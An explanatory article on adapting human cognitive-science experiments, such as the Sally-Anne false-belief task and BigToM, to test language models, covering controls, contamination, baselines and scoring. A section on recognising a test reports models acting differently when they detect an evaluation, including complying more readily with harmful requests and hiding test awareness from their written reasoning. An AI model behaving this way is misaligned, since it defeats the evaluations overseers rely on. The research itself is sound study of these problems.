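# Testing language models' social reasoning with experiments from human cognitive science

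## What these experiments are and why they are given to language models

Cognitive scientists study how people reason about one another largely through small experiments. A participant reads a short story, called a vignette, and answers a question about it. The experimenter changes one or a few details between participants. Some experiments instead use puppets or a simple device, such as a set of locked boxes. The questions are ordinary, such as where a character will look for her book, who caused an accident, or whether an action was permissible. Since about 2022, researchers have given the same materials to large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, and compared their answers with people's. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) call this practice "machine psychology" in their paper *Machine Psychology*.

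### How a small story supports a conclusion

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, wrote a story about Sean, who puts a book in a box. In one version Sean watches Anna move the book from the box to a basket and then goes to the kitchen for something to eat. In the other he goes to the kitchen first, and Anna moves the book while he is away. Both versions end with Sean coming back to read more of the book, and the reader completes a sentence such as "Sean thinks the book is in the...". The people, the objects and the final position of the book are the same in both, so the experimenter credits any difference in the answers to what Sean saw. The calculation is a subtraction:

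effect = (share answering "box" when Sean was away) − (share answering "box" when Sean watched)

The feature that varies, here whether Sean saw the move, is a factor, and each version of the story is a condition.

All of this holds only if nothing else has changed. A reader might favour whichever place the story mentioned first, or last, so Trott and colleagues mentioned each place twice and varied the order. They also worded the final sentence in two ways. Together, these variations gave 16 versions of each of 12 stories, or 192 passages in all.

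A case in the *Design* chapter of the textbook *Experimentology* shows why precautions like these matter. In 2010, Kovács, Téglás and Endress showed people a cartoon in which a character watched a ball go behind a screen. The character's belief about the ball was irrelevant to the task, yet it changed how fast people reported whether the ball was there, which looked like automatic mind-reading. Other laboratories replicated the effect. But participants also had to press a key when the character left, to prove they were paying attention, and in two of the four conditions the character left a few seconds later than in the others. When Phillips and colleagues equalised the timing in 2015, or dropped the key press, the effect disappeared, which showed that the mind-reading explanation was wrong.

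Experimenters often vary two factors at once. In a 2007 study by Young and colleagues, which the same chapter uses as its example, Grace puts a white powder in her friend's coffee. Grace either believes the powder is harmful or does not, and the friend either comes to harm or does not. Participants rated the act in each of the four conditions from 1 (forbidden) to 4 (permissible). The rating falls if Grace believes the powder is harmful, and it also falls if her friend is harmed, but adding the two drops together would put the rating below 1 when both are true. The effect of Grace's belief therefore depends on what happened to her friend. Statisticians call this an interaction, and two separate experiments that each varied one factor would miss it.

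### Sally and Anne

A construct is the ability or tendency that a test is meant to measure. For Sean's book, the construct is part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. The best-known test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner devised in 1983. *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) adapted Wimmer and Perner's puppet play into the version most people have heard of.

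An experimenter shows a child two dolls, Sally, who has a basket, and Anne, who has a box. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is gone, Anne moves the marble to her box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move and still believes the marble is where she left it.

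The experimenter also asks two control questions. The reality question is where the marble really is, and a child who answers correctly has followed the move. The memory question is where the marble was in the beginning, and a child who answers correctly has not forgotten. If a child gets both right and still says that Sally will look in the box, inattention and forgetting are poor explanations for the error. The child has predicted Sally's search from where the marble is instead of where she thinks it is.

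Sally's belief must be false for the task to test whether a child is reasoning about her mind. If she had watched the move, a child could predict where she would search just by knowing where the marble was. Predictions based on her belief and on the marble's location differ only when her belief is false. Bloom and German (2000), in a critique of the task, credit this point to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, among others.

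Young children's mistakes are informative for the same reason. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) pooled 178 studies in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* and found that preschoolers move from below chance to above chance as they get older, in every country and on every variant of the task they examined. The youngest children score below chance because they reliably name the place where the object really is, rather than guessing. When an older child names the other place, Wellman and colleagues take it as evidence that the child knows actions depend on beliefs and not just on the situation.

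Failure is harder to interpret, since a child also needs memory, attention and enough language to follow the question. In 1990 Debbie Zaitchik devised a control that addresses part of this problem, and the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe describes it in The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*. Sally photographs the marble's first hiding place before Anne moves it, and the child says where the marble will be in the picture. The photograph is out of date just as Sally's belief is, but the child doesn't have to reason about a mind. A child who answers correctly about the photograph but not about Sally's belief does not have a general problem with stories structured this way.

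Even a clean pass means something only against a background. The child has the same kind of brain as adults whose grasp of other people nobody doubts, and has not read the literature on false-belief tasks. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, treats such background knowledge as a prior probability, and the simplest case shows how much work the prior does. Let A be the hypothesis that the respondent keeps track of what Sally believes, and B the hypothesis that the respondent repeats an answer learned from earlier copies of the test. Then

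P(A | pass) / P(B | pass) = [P(pass | A) / P(pass | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

Both hypotheses predict "basket", so the first ratio on the right is close to 1 and the answer hardly changes the odds between them. This does no harm when testing a four-year-old, because B was never a serious possibility. But B is a very serious possibility for a language model, because its training text includes the tests and descriptions of how people answer them, as *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) points out. Language models also don't share the brain that humans have in common. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) concludes that a model's score on a human test does not yet measure the human trait, and that someone would have to validate the test afresh for models. A less drastic response is to write items on which A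 and B predict different answers, though researchers still disagree about what a pass on such items would show.

Psychologists faced a similar problem when testing animals. In 1904 a German commission declared that a horse named Clever Hans, who tapped out answers with a hoof, could genuinely do arithmetic. Three years later Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans had been reading the questioner's face, and failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight. Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* and complains, fairly, that control experiments like Pfungst's are rare in AI testing.

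### The parts of a language model that matter here

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one; Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". To write a reply, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. An experimenter can therefore either let the model write an answer or read off the probabilities. Trott and colleagues read off the probabilities for Sean's book. They took the logarithm of each word's probability and subtracted the value for "basket" from the value for "box", so a positive number meant the model gave "box" the higher probability.

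Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a large body of text. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses examples of instructions being followed and ratings in which people mark the replies they prefer. Reasoning models are also trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. These stages make a model's answers harder for psychologists to interpret, because an answer about blame or kindness may come from patterns in the original text or from what the raters liked. Trott and colleagues avoided models trained on human ratings because they wanted to know how much a model could learn from exposure to language alone.

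### Why study the behaviour and not the machinery

Researchers test language models with stories about marbles partly because outsiders, unlike developers, usually cannot inspect the numbers inside a model. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, note that most providers of closed models do not publish a model's size, the amount of text it was trained on, or whether and how it was tuned to follow instructions. Anyone with access can still ask such a model questions. Yax and Palminteri (2026), in *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, add that the scale of the models is another obstacle, and observe that psychology developed its methods to study minds without access to the neural hardware.

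Hagendorff and colleagues give further reasons for studying behaviour, which would hold even if every developer published everything. Users encounter a model's behaviour directly, and it is often too complex to predict from what anyone currently understands about the model's internals. Many of the interesting behaviours also appear only in large models, where behavioural methods work as well as in small ones. Sean Trott similarly argues in *In cautious defense of LLM-ology* that someone who has a model's weights, the numbers set during training, still needs a shorter description to explain how the model responds to a whole class of stories.

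Hagendorff and colleagues want machine psychology in this sense to use hypothesis-driven experiments from psychology. In such an experiment, a respondent with construct X should show behaviour Y, a respondent without it should show Z, and controls rule out other causes of Y. This differs from the usual way of testing AI, the benchmark, which ranks models by their scores on a fixed set of questions. It also differs from asking a model to describe itself, which Hagendorff and colleagues distrust because the replies change so much with the wording of the prompt.

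Secrecy about training is a reason to study behaviour, but it also makes behaviour harder to interpret, because nobody outside the company can check whether the training data contain test items or close copies of them, a problem known as contamination. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* argues that for language models, though not for people, evidence from inside the system is better than behaviour for distinguishing between rival explanations. That may well be right where such evidence exists, but mostly it doesn't. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds that behavioural evidence dominates on every question about machine cognition it considers, and that other kinds of evidence are mostly absent for models working as agents.

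The first studies, in 2022 and 2023, dealt mainly with OpenAI's GPT-3 and its immediate successors. Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 classic decision problems and found some of the biases that people show. Sap and colleagues reported that it struggled with theory-of-mind questions, while Trott and colleagues found it sensitive to what a character in a story had seen, though less so than people. Michal Kosinski then proposed that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in newer models, and Tomer Ullman responded by showing that small changes to the stories made GPT-3.5 fail. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, compare what followed to a game of "Whac-a-Model", in which each new model is given a new test. These early results are now dated. By 2024, Hagendorff and colleagues had reported that the human-like biases had largely disappeared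 from the latest models, and OpenAI has since retired the version of GPT-3 that Trott and colleagues tested.

### Five kinds of result

Studies in this field report different measures of a model's performance, and only accuracy, the share of items a respondent gets right, requires correct answers. Accuracy works for the Sally-Anne question, because the story settles what Sally believes, but not for the story of Grace and the powder, where the experimenter has no answer key.

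The effect of a factor is how much the answers change when that one detail changes, and a model can show an effect without being accurate. For example, a model might give "box" a probability of 0.9 when Sean was away and 0.6 when he watched. If the likelier word counts as its answer, it answers "box" both times and scores 50%, the same as chance. But Sean's knowledge still changes the probability of "box" by 0.3. For this reason, Trott and colleagues report both accuracy and the effect in their 2026 study of 41 models. For moral vignettes, the effect is often the main result, and the important comparison is with a human baseline, meaning the answers of people given the same items.

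Some experiments record a search process, the order in which a respondent tries things. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026) compares 100 children with agents built on GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as they try keys on boxes. It measures how many different pairings each tried, how often each returned to an old pairing, and how long each kept matching keys to boxes by colour. None of these measures has a correct value, although each attempt either opens the box or fails. The comparison is only descriptive because the agents' conditions differed in how reliable the keys were and how much the agents could observe.

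Consistency across framings is the degree to which answers stay the same when the wording changes but the substance does not. Measuring it requires a defensible claim that the two versions ask the same thing, rather than a right answer. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reworded moral scenarios and found that models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, did not reliably stay in line with people's answers to the new wording. Consistency also does not show whether answers are good, since a model can be perfectly consistent and hold a view that most people would find appalling.

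A fitted parameter takes the most machinery. The researcher starts from a cognitive model, a mathematical account of how a person gets from goals and beliefs to a choice, and finds the numbers that make it best reproduce the answers. One of the accounts in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) treats a respondent's estimate of a quantity as a weighted average:

estimate = w × (the value presented) + (1 − w) × (a fixed prior expectation)

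Fitting the account to many answers gives an estimate of w, the weight on the evidence. The same approach works for choices that have no correct answer. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) uses regression to estimate how much each feature of an option counts in a model's choices, and claims only that the model behaves as if a feature were more important. This caution is needed because fitting produces a number whether or not anything in the respondent corresponds to it, so a fitted parameter can be trusted no more than the account it comes from.

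## Adapting a human experiment for a language model

Before testing a model, the researcher has to decide what the experiment measures, which human study to borrow, how to put it into words, whose answers to compare with the model's and how many stories to write. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues documented these decisions unusually fully in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023). They built BigToM, a set of 5,000 theory-of-mind questions drawn from 200 stories, and used it to test people, GPT-4 and several other models of the time.

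### The construct and its rivals

The first step is to define the construct and list every other way a respondent could get the answers right. Gandhi and colleagues defined theirs as a small causal graph in which what a character perceives determines what she believes, and her beliefs and desires together determine what she does. A respondent with theory of mind, in this sense, can infer one part of the graph from the others. A respondent without it could still answer correctly by missing the change in the story, repeating whichever belief the story mentions, or recalling the answer to a similar story from its training text. Each of these alternative explanations needs its own control condition.

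A failure can also have more than one explanation. In some of Tomer Ullman's altered stories, the container is transparent, so the character can see what is in it regardless of the label. GPT-4 did badly on such items, but Gandhi and colleagues found that it succeeded once they added a sentence saying that the character can see through the container. They concluded that the model had trouble working out what is visible, not what a person comes to believe by seeing it. But working out what another person can see is arguably part of theory of mind. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) sorts the tests using a taxonomy that includes percepts as one of its seven categories. No result will settle that disagreement, so researchers have to define theory of mind before they test for it.

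The definition also limits what the researcher can claim. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, separates four claims: that a model is a usable tool for a task such as coding text, that its behaviour fits a psychological description, that its answers match those of some human population, and that it works by processes like ours. Each claim requires more evidence than the one before, and Lin criticizes some studies for claiming theory of mind on evidence that would only justify using the model as a tool.

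### Choosing an experiment and putting it into words

A model's failure to show an effect is uninformative if people don't reliably show it either. The famous cartoon experiment whose result turned out to depend on the timing of a key press would therefore have been a poor choice. Still, published effects of the kind researchers borrow seem to hold up fairly well. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converted 258 experiments from 100 papers into a common format and re-ran a random 15 of them with 521 new participants. The new averages matched the original ones with a mean R² of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to the same experiments reached 0.62.

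Converting an experiment took Wu and colleagues about an hour. An AI agent drafted the new version, and a researcher compared it side by side with the original and sent back corrections until both contained the same information and questions. A single file then produced both the web page for people and the prompt for models, which removes one common source of accidental differences.

A faithful conversion can still change the task, because the text states things that a human participant would have to see. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people judge which of three lines matches a reference line after hearing several confederates give the same wrong answer. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) converted this experiment to text, and one model replied that it was following the group even though the correct line was 15 units long. A model that has the lengths only has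 to compare numbers, whereas a person has to look at the lines. Stories about beliefs have the same problem. A child watching Sally and Anne must notice that Sally is out of the room, but a BigToM story states that the character did not notice the change. The story tests whether a model can infer what the character believes from what the character perceives, but not whether it can infer what the character perceives from the scene.

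Keeping the pictures doesn't solve this either, because a low score on video may reflect poor vision as much as poor social reasoning. Wu and colleagues found a best fit to human answers of 0.59 for text experiments and 0.43 for video. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the Sally-Anne task by having respondents move characters and objects between rooms so that a character ends up with a specified belief. Each kind of respondent used a medium that suited it, with models issuing written commands and people clicking and dragging on a screen. This is probably fairer to the people, but any difference in scores could now come from the interface.

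### Writing the stories

Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4 (the March 2023 version) to write the text for all 200 of their stories. They turned the causal graph into a list of slots, added three example stories, and had the model fill each slot with one sentence. A program then assembled the sentences into different versions of each story.

One of the results is about Mei, a pearl diver in a Japanese village who wants a perfect pearl for her grandmother's birthday. She spots an oyster of the right size and age and believes that it contains a pearl. An octopus then opens the oyster, which turns out to be empty, and swims away. GPT-4 also supplied a sentence in which Mei notices the octopus, another in which she does not, and what she would do in each case. These pieces give six main versions:

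| Question | Belief | How the story ends | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward to belief: does Mei think the oyster holds a pearl? | True | Mei notices the octopus | No, she thinks it is empty |
| | False | Mei does not notice the octopus | Yes |
| Forward to action: what will Mei do? | True | Mei notices the octopus | Look for another oyster |
| | False | Mei does not notice the octopus | Dive for this one |
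| Backward to belief: does Mei think the oyster holds a pearl? | True | Mei looks for another oyster | No, she thinks it is empty |
| | False | Mei dives for this one | Yes |

The forward questions follow the arrows of the graph. To predict what Mei will do, the respondent has to infer a belief that the ending doesn't state, and then combine it with what she wants:

P(action | percept, desire) = Σ over beliefs of P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief | percept)

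The backward question runs against the arrows. The story leaves out whether Mei saw the octopus, so the respondent must allow for both possibilities:

P(belief | action, desire) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × Σ over percepts of P(belief | percept) × P(percept)

People also find this harder. They chose the intended answer 82% of the time in the true-belief version and 72% in the false-belief version. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the difficulty to real uncertainty about whether the character had found out.

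Some of the difficulty may lie in the test items. In one published backward story, a gust of wind blows a teacher's parcel off her doorstep and a neighbour replaces it with one containing a scarf. The teacher "retrieves the original package with the book", but according to the answer key she believes the package contains a scarf. It isn't clear which package the question means. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 made common-sense errors in 1–2% of cases, mostly about what a character was aware of, and broke the required structure in another 2–3%, which their program could detect and discard. Older models made too many mistakes for even repeated automatic checking and revision to fix.

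Two members of the BigToM team independently reviewed 100 of the 200 stories in all their versions, and gave average ratings of 4.33 and 4.35 out of 5 for whether each item tested the intended behaviour. Then 200 online participants rated items for clarity, coherence and lack of ambiguity, with 20 ratings for each item. BigToM scored 1.15 points higher on average than SocialIQa, an earlier crowd-written set, and 0.26 higher than stories written by researchers. The second difference is slightly inflated because the researchers' stories included nine of Ullman's deliberately awkward ones, which got the lowest ratings. The participants rated only forward-belief items, so nobody outside the team checked the backward-belief items, on which people later did worst.

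GPT-4 wrote the test and then took it, which may have given it an advantage. Gandhi and colleagues respond that filling in one sentence at a time, with all the facts in view, is easier than inferring a fact that the story leaves out. To check, they had Claude 2 write a second set of questions. GPT-4 scored about as well on that set as on its own, and better than Claude 2 did. This addresses the objection well for questions with a correct answer, but less well for machine-generated moral dilemmas, where the generating model's views can shape which options look reasonable.

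### Matched controls

The two versions of a forward question differ only in the sentence that says whether Mei notices the octopus. The researcher needs both because a respondent that missed the octopus would say each time that Mei expects a pearl, which is right in the false-belief version but wrong in the true-belief version. Gandhi and colleagues therefore counted a false-belief answer as a success only if the respondent also passed the matching true-belief version.

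A respondent could produce the same pattern of answers by repeating the belief mentioned earlier in the story, so each version comes with and without the sentence stating that Mei believes there is a pearl. In another control, the octopus is replaced by a school of bright fish that swims past without disturbing the oyster. If answers change depending on whether Mei notices the fish, the respondent is reacting to the word "notices" rather than to anything she could have learned. Each story has 24 versions that combine three kinds of question, two belief conditions, two kinds of event, and the belief stated or left out. In a 25th version, the question is only what Mei believes after she first sees the oyster. With 200 stories, this gives the 5,000 items.

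### Contamination

None of these controls helps if the model has already seen the stories, or has read what such tests measure and how people usually answer them. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four standard questionnaires about personality, values and morality. When the key word of an item was blanked out, the models supplied it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 supplied it 79% of the time. When told to answer so that it would get a particular score, GPT-5 missed by 0.10 points on average, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73. The models also named the trait that each item measures almost perfectly, but this is weaker evidence of contamination, since anyone who understands "talkative" can connect it with extraversion.

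The evidence is mixed on whether such knowledge changes the results. Wu and colleagues showed models the materials of 175 experiments and asked for the title of the source paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of them and Claude Opus 4.7 for five. Models did not match human answers significantly better on experiments whose titles they came closer to recalling. This is mildly reassuring, but recalling a title is a narrow test, since a model could have learned a finding from textbooks without being able to name the paper. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points the other way. It reports that changing the surface wording of benchmark questions lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points in ethics but only 5.1 in mathematics, and that two-thirds of the philosophy questions it checked appeared on the web. Memorised wording would explain the larger drop in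 ethics, though ethics questions may also be inherently more sensitive to wording.

Writing new items is the standard remedy, and it rules out recall of the exact text. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls this the gold standard but adds that a minor variation on an old question might reasonably count as contamination too. Mei's oyster is new, but false-belief stories have featured a character who misses a change since 1983. New items can also enter training data once they are published. BigToM has been public since 2023, so a model trained in 2026 may well have seen it. Keeping a set unpublished only slows this, because testing a closed model means sending the items to its developer. Hu and colleagues warn of "training away", in which developers keep updating a model on new test items so that it looks more sophisticated while its underlying computations stay the same. Other researchers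 also can't check an unpublished set for bad items like the one about the parcel.

Researchers can also alter the surface details of a known item. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) moved the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley, into the sky, and most of the models it tested gave answers inconsistent with their answers to the classic wording. Consistent answers after such a change do not depend on the exact text, but inconsistent ones could result from either memorisation or the oddness of a flying trolley. Researchers have renamed the "blicket detector", a well-known device from studies of children's causal learning. The new name stops a model from retrieving the literature by keyword, but the model could still recognise the device from how it works.

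### Recognising a test

A model that has never seen an item can still recognise that it is in an experiment and answer differently as a result. This problem is separate from already knowing the answer, and it affects different kinds of question most. A respondent that knows it is being tested should just try to answer correctly about Mei's oyster, but when asked about blame, it might give the answer it thinks the experimenter expects, or the most respectable one.

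Bose separated the two problems by varying them independently. Half of the prompts named the experiment ("Asch") and half presented it as a routine task. Each half included both the textbook materials and invented ones, such as strings of symbols in place of lines. The three open models he tested almost never followed the wrong majority when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B followed the majority 83% of the time with lines and 39% with symbols, stating the correct answer and then overriding it. The other two, both Llama models, hardly changed. When the prompt also described the model as warm and cooperative, the larger Llama followed the majority 46% of the time with lines but only 4% with symbols, which looks like recall of a particular famous experiment.

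These results show that a model can perform a known effect on request, but not that it would recognize the experiment unaided. Bose told the models what the experiment was, and the word "conformity" in a prompt may work as an instruction to conform. Other evidence suggests that models often detect tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found, across 15 models, that the internal difference between test prompts and ordinary use grows with model size. But *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that such internal signals mostly track the structured format of benchmark questions and do not carry over to free-form prompts. This suggests that a vignette in plain prose is less likely to trigger these signals than a story followed by options labelled A and B.

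The evidence on whether models answer differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models sometimes behave differently when they detect an evaluation, including by complying more readily with harmful requests if nothing real seems to be at stake. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which a reasoning model's remark that it was being tested had little effect on what it did. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Most of this research concerns safety tests, and it is unclear how far it applies to the stories used in social-reasoning experiments.

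In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), one model playing a sceptical character complained of a "lightning round" of scenarios, and such remarks became more frequent as the session went on because every question came in the same conversation. Researchers can easily avoid this by starting a new conversation for each item. They can also count how often a model mentions being tested, but a low count is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test. The 2026 forum review *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Anthropic's Mythos model behaving as if it knew it was being tested, with no trace of this in its written reasoning.

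### Whose answers to compare with

Published human answers are free and often come from large samples, but they can be reused only if the wording is identical. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* shows why, using 30 moral scenarios and 374 new raters. In one scenario, a man cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him". Changing "shame" to "shave" moved people's average rating from −2.94 to 0.48 on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4, while GPT-4o mini's rating moved only from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all 30 reworded scenarios, the model's ratings correlated at 0.98 with people's ratings of the original wording but at only 0.53 with people's ratings of the new wording. A researcher who had reworded the items to avoid contamination and kept the old human data would have reported almost perfect agreement. The paper tested models that are now old, and some of its rewordings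 are odd, such as one about an elderly mosquito, but the need for identical wording doesn't depend on either.

So new items need new human answers. If the wording hasn't changed, re-running a sample of the items, as Wu and colleagues did, is a reasonable compromise. The baseline also depends on how many people take part and who they are. Gandhi and colleagues recruited 20 for their main comparison. Slater and colleagues recruited 40, each of whom attempted 15 of the 600 tasks, so every task got a single human attempt. They also excluded anyone who failed either of two easy practice tasks, and they say their baseline therefore represents online workers who could already do a basic version. The exclusion is sensible, since some failures would come from a confusing interface, but they didn't screen the models in the same way.

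### How many stories

Using more items makes the result more precise. If a model answers about 80% of questions correctly, 50 independent stories give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and 200 stories give about 5.5. The researcher should fix the number of items in advance to avoid stopping when the results look good.

The word "independent" matters a great deal. Suppose a researcher takes five stories and produces 40 variants of each by changing names, objects and places. A model that misunderstands one story will tend to misunderstand all its variants, so the later ones add little information. The usual correction depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between stories. With n items in groups of m,

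effective number of items = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.27 among model answers to the same prompt, which is a realistic value to use here. At that correlation, 200 variants of five stories (40 per story) are equivalent to 200 / (1 + 39 × 0.27), or about 17 independent items. The margin of error is then 3.4 times what a researcher would calculate by treating all 200 as independent. Adding more variants hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 5 / 0.27, or about 18.5. Variants that differ only in names would probably be more strongly correlated, which would make the effective number even smaller.

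Errors this large occur in practice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that, for a reading test with several questions on each passage, the properly calculated uncertainty was three times the naive estimate. Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't solve this, because it averages out the randomness in the model's replies but not the chance effect of which stories the researcher wrote.

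Comparing two versions of the same story helps, because whatever makes the story easy or hard affects both versions and largely cancels out. But with five stories, the researcher still has only five differences to average and can't know whether a sixth story would behave the same way. Statistical models can allow for the grouping. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends one with separate terms for the group and for the question within it, and shows that leaving out the question term loses the benefit of comparing language models on the same questions. However, Lin warns against relying on the conventional corrections when there are very few groups.

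BigToM does well by this standard, because each of its 25 conditions contains 200 different stories. But 200 is an upper limit on the number of independent stories per condition, because one model wrote them all from the same three examples, and Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences tend to follow similar patterns.

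## Asking the question and scoring the answer

Once the stories are ready, the researcher has to get an answer from the model and score it. The researcher can measure the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, offer lettered options, let the model reply freely and code the text, or let it reason in writing before it answers. The same model can give different answers to the same story under different methods.

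### Reading off probabilities

For Sean's book, this means comparing "box" with "basket". A psychologist would have to ask a person the same question many times to find out how strongly they lean towards one answer, whereas a single query to a model gives the exact figure. The comparison also detects preferences too weak to show in a single reply.

Raw probabilities depend on more than the story, though. A long answer tends to be less probable than a short one, because its probability is the product of more tokens, and a stock phrase is more probable than an unusual one. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, had this problem with a task in which the two possible answers were whole passages of different lengths. They corrected for how probable each passage was without the story. In simplified form:

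score = log P(answer | story) − log P(answer | no story)

An answer now scores well only if the story makes it more likely than it already was.

The main drawback is that many providers don't release the probabilities. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, had to leave out Anthropic's Claude for this reason, and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) could get them for only 7 of its 25 models. Providers can also withdraw access, as OpenAI mostly did for one GPT-3.5 model two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), the best-known paper on the subject.

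Hu and Levy compared two ways of measuring a model's knowledge of language. In the direct method, the model continues a text such as "The keys to the cabinet", and the researcher checks whether "are" is more probable than "is". In the second method, the same text appears inside a question about which word is likely to come next. The researcher compares probabilities in both cases, so the methods differ only in whether the model has to answer a question. The experiments covered finishing 606 sentences, choosing the more plausible word in 395 pairs, and judging grammar in 735 pairs of sentences, presented first singly and then together. The six models, three versions of Flan-T5 and three of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, nearly always did at least as well with the direct method as with any of three question wordings. The two methods agreed less as the task and the question moved further from next-word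 prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

### What the question itself demands

A child's wrong answer is ambiguous in the same way. An auxiliary demand is anything a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) distinguish these demands from difficulty. For example, larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, but turning the sums into word problems adds an auxiliary demand.

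They expected auxiliary demands to hurt weak models most, as they do young children, and tested 13 open models without post-training, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. On number patterns and trick questions, they compared having the model write an answer with having it choose between given answers. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. On word prediction and grammar, they compared asking the model a question with using the direct method. The less demanding methods, choosing an answer and the direct method, generally gave better results. Their advantage shrank significantly with model size for number patterns (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, more marginally, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for trick questions. One model followed through its training also showed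 its abilities earlier when tested with the less demanding methods. A small model that fails a lettered question about Sean's beliefs may therefore be having trouble with the letters.

The advantage reverses in larger and newer models. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters on grammar. Models below 70 billion did better with the direct method, and the larger ones did better when asked. Yet the two methods often disagreed about individual sentences, with a kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) of only about 0.25. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than expected from how similar the models are to each other. This suggests that the two methods draw on partly different knowledge, so one can't simply replace the other. A researcher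 who wants to know what a model could learn from text alone should probably use the direct method, and one who wants to know what an assistant will tell its users should ask it. All of this evidence comes from language and puzzles, so applying it to stories about people requires an assumption that it carries over.

### Lettered options and their order

Lettered options work with every model and are easy to score. They measure which of the researcher's answers the model selects, which may differ from the answer it would generate without the options. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) raised the number of options in moral dilemmas from two to four, and the values behind the chosen options shifted for both people and models.

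The order of the options matters too. Suppose a model picks answer X 70% of the time when X comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. Then

mean preference = (70 + 40) / 2 = 55%

order effect = 70 − 40 = 30 percentage points

A researcher would report a clear majority for X using only the first order and a clear majority against it using only the second. The mean of the two is a better estimate, but it should be reported with the order effect. A model that always picks the first option has a mean preference of 50%, which could be mistaken for indecision, and an order effect of 100 points. Song and colleagues average the log-odds instead of the percentages. In this example the result is almost the same (55.5%), but for a model at 99% and 50%, averaging the percentages gives about 75% and averaging the log-odds gives about 91%, so researchers should state which method they used.

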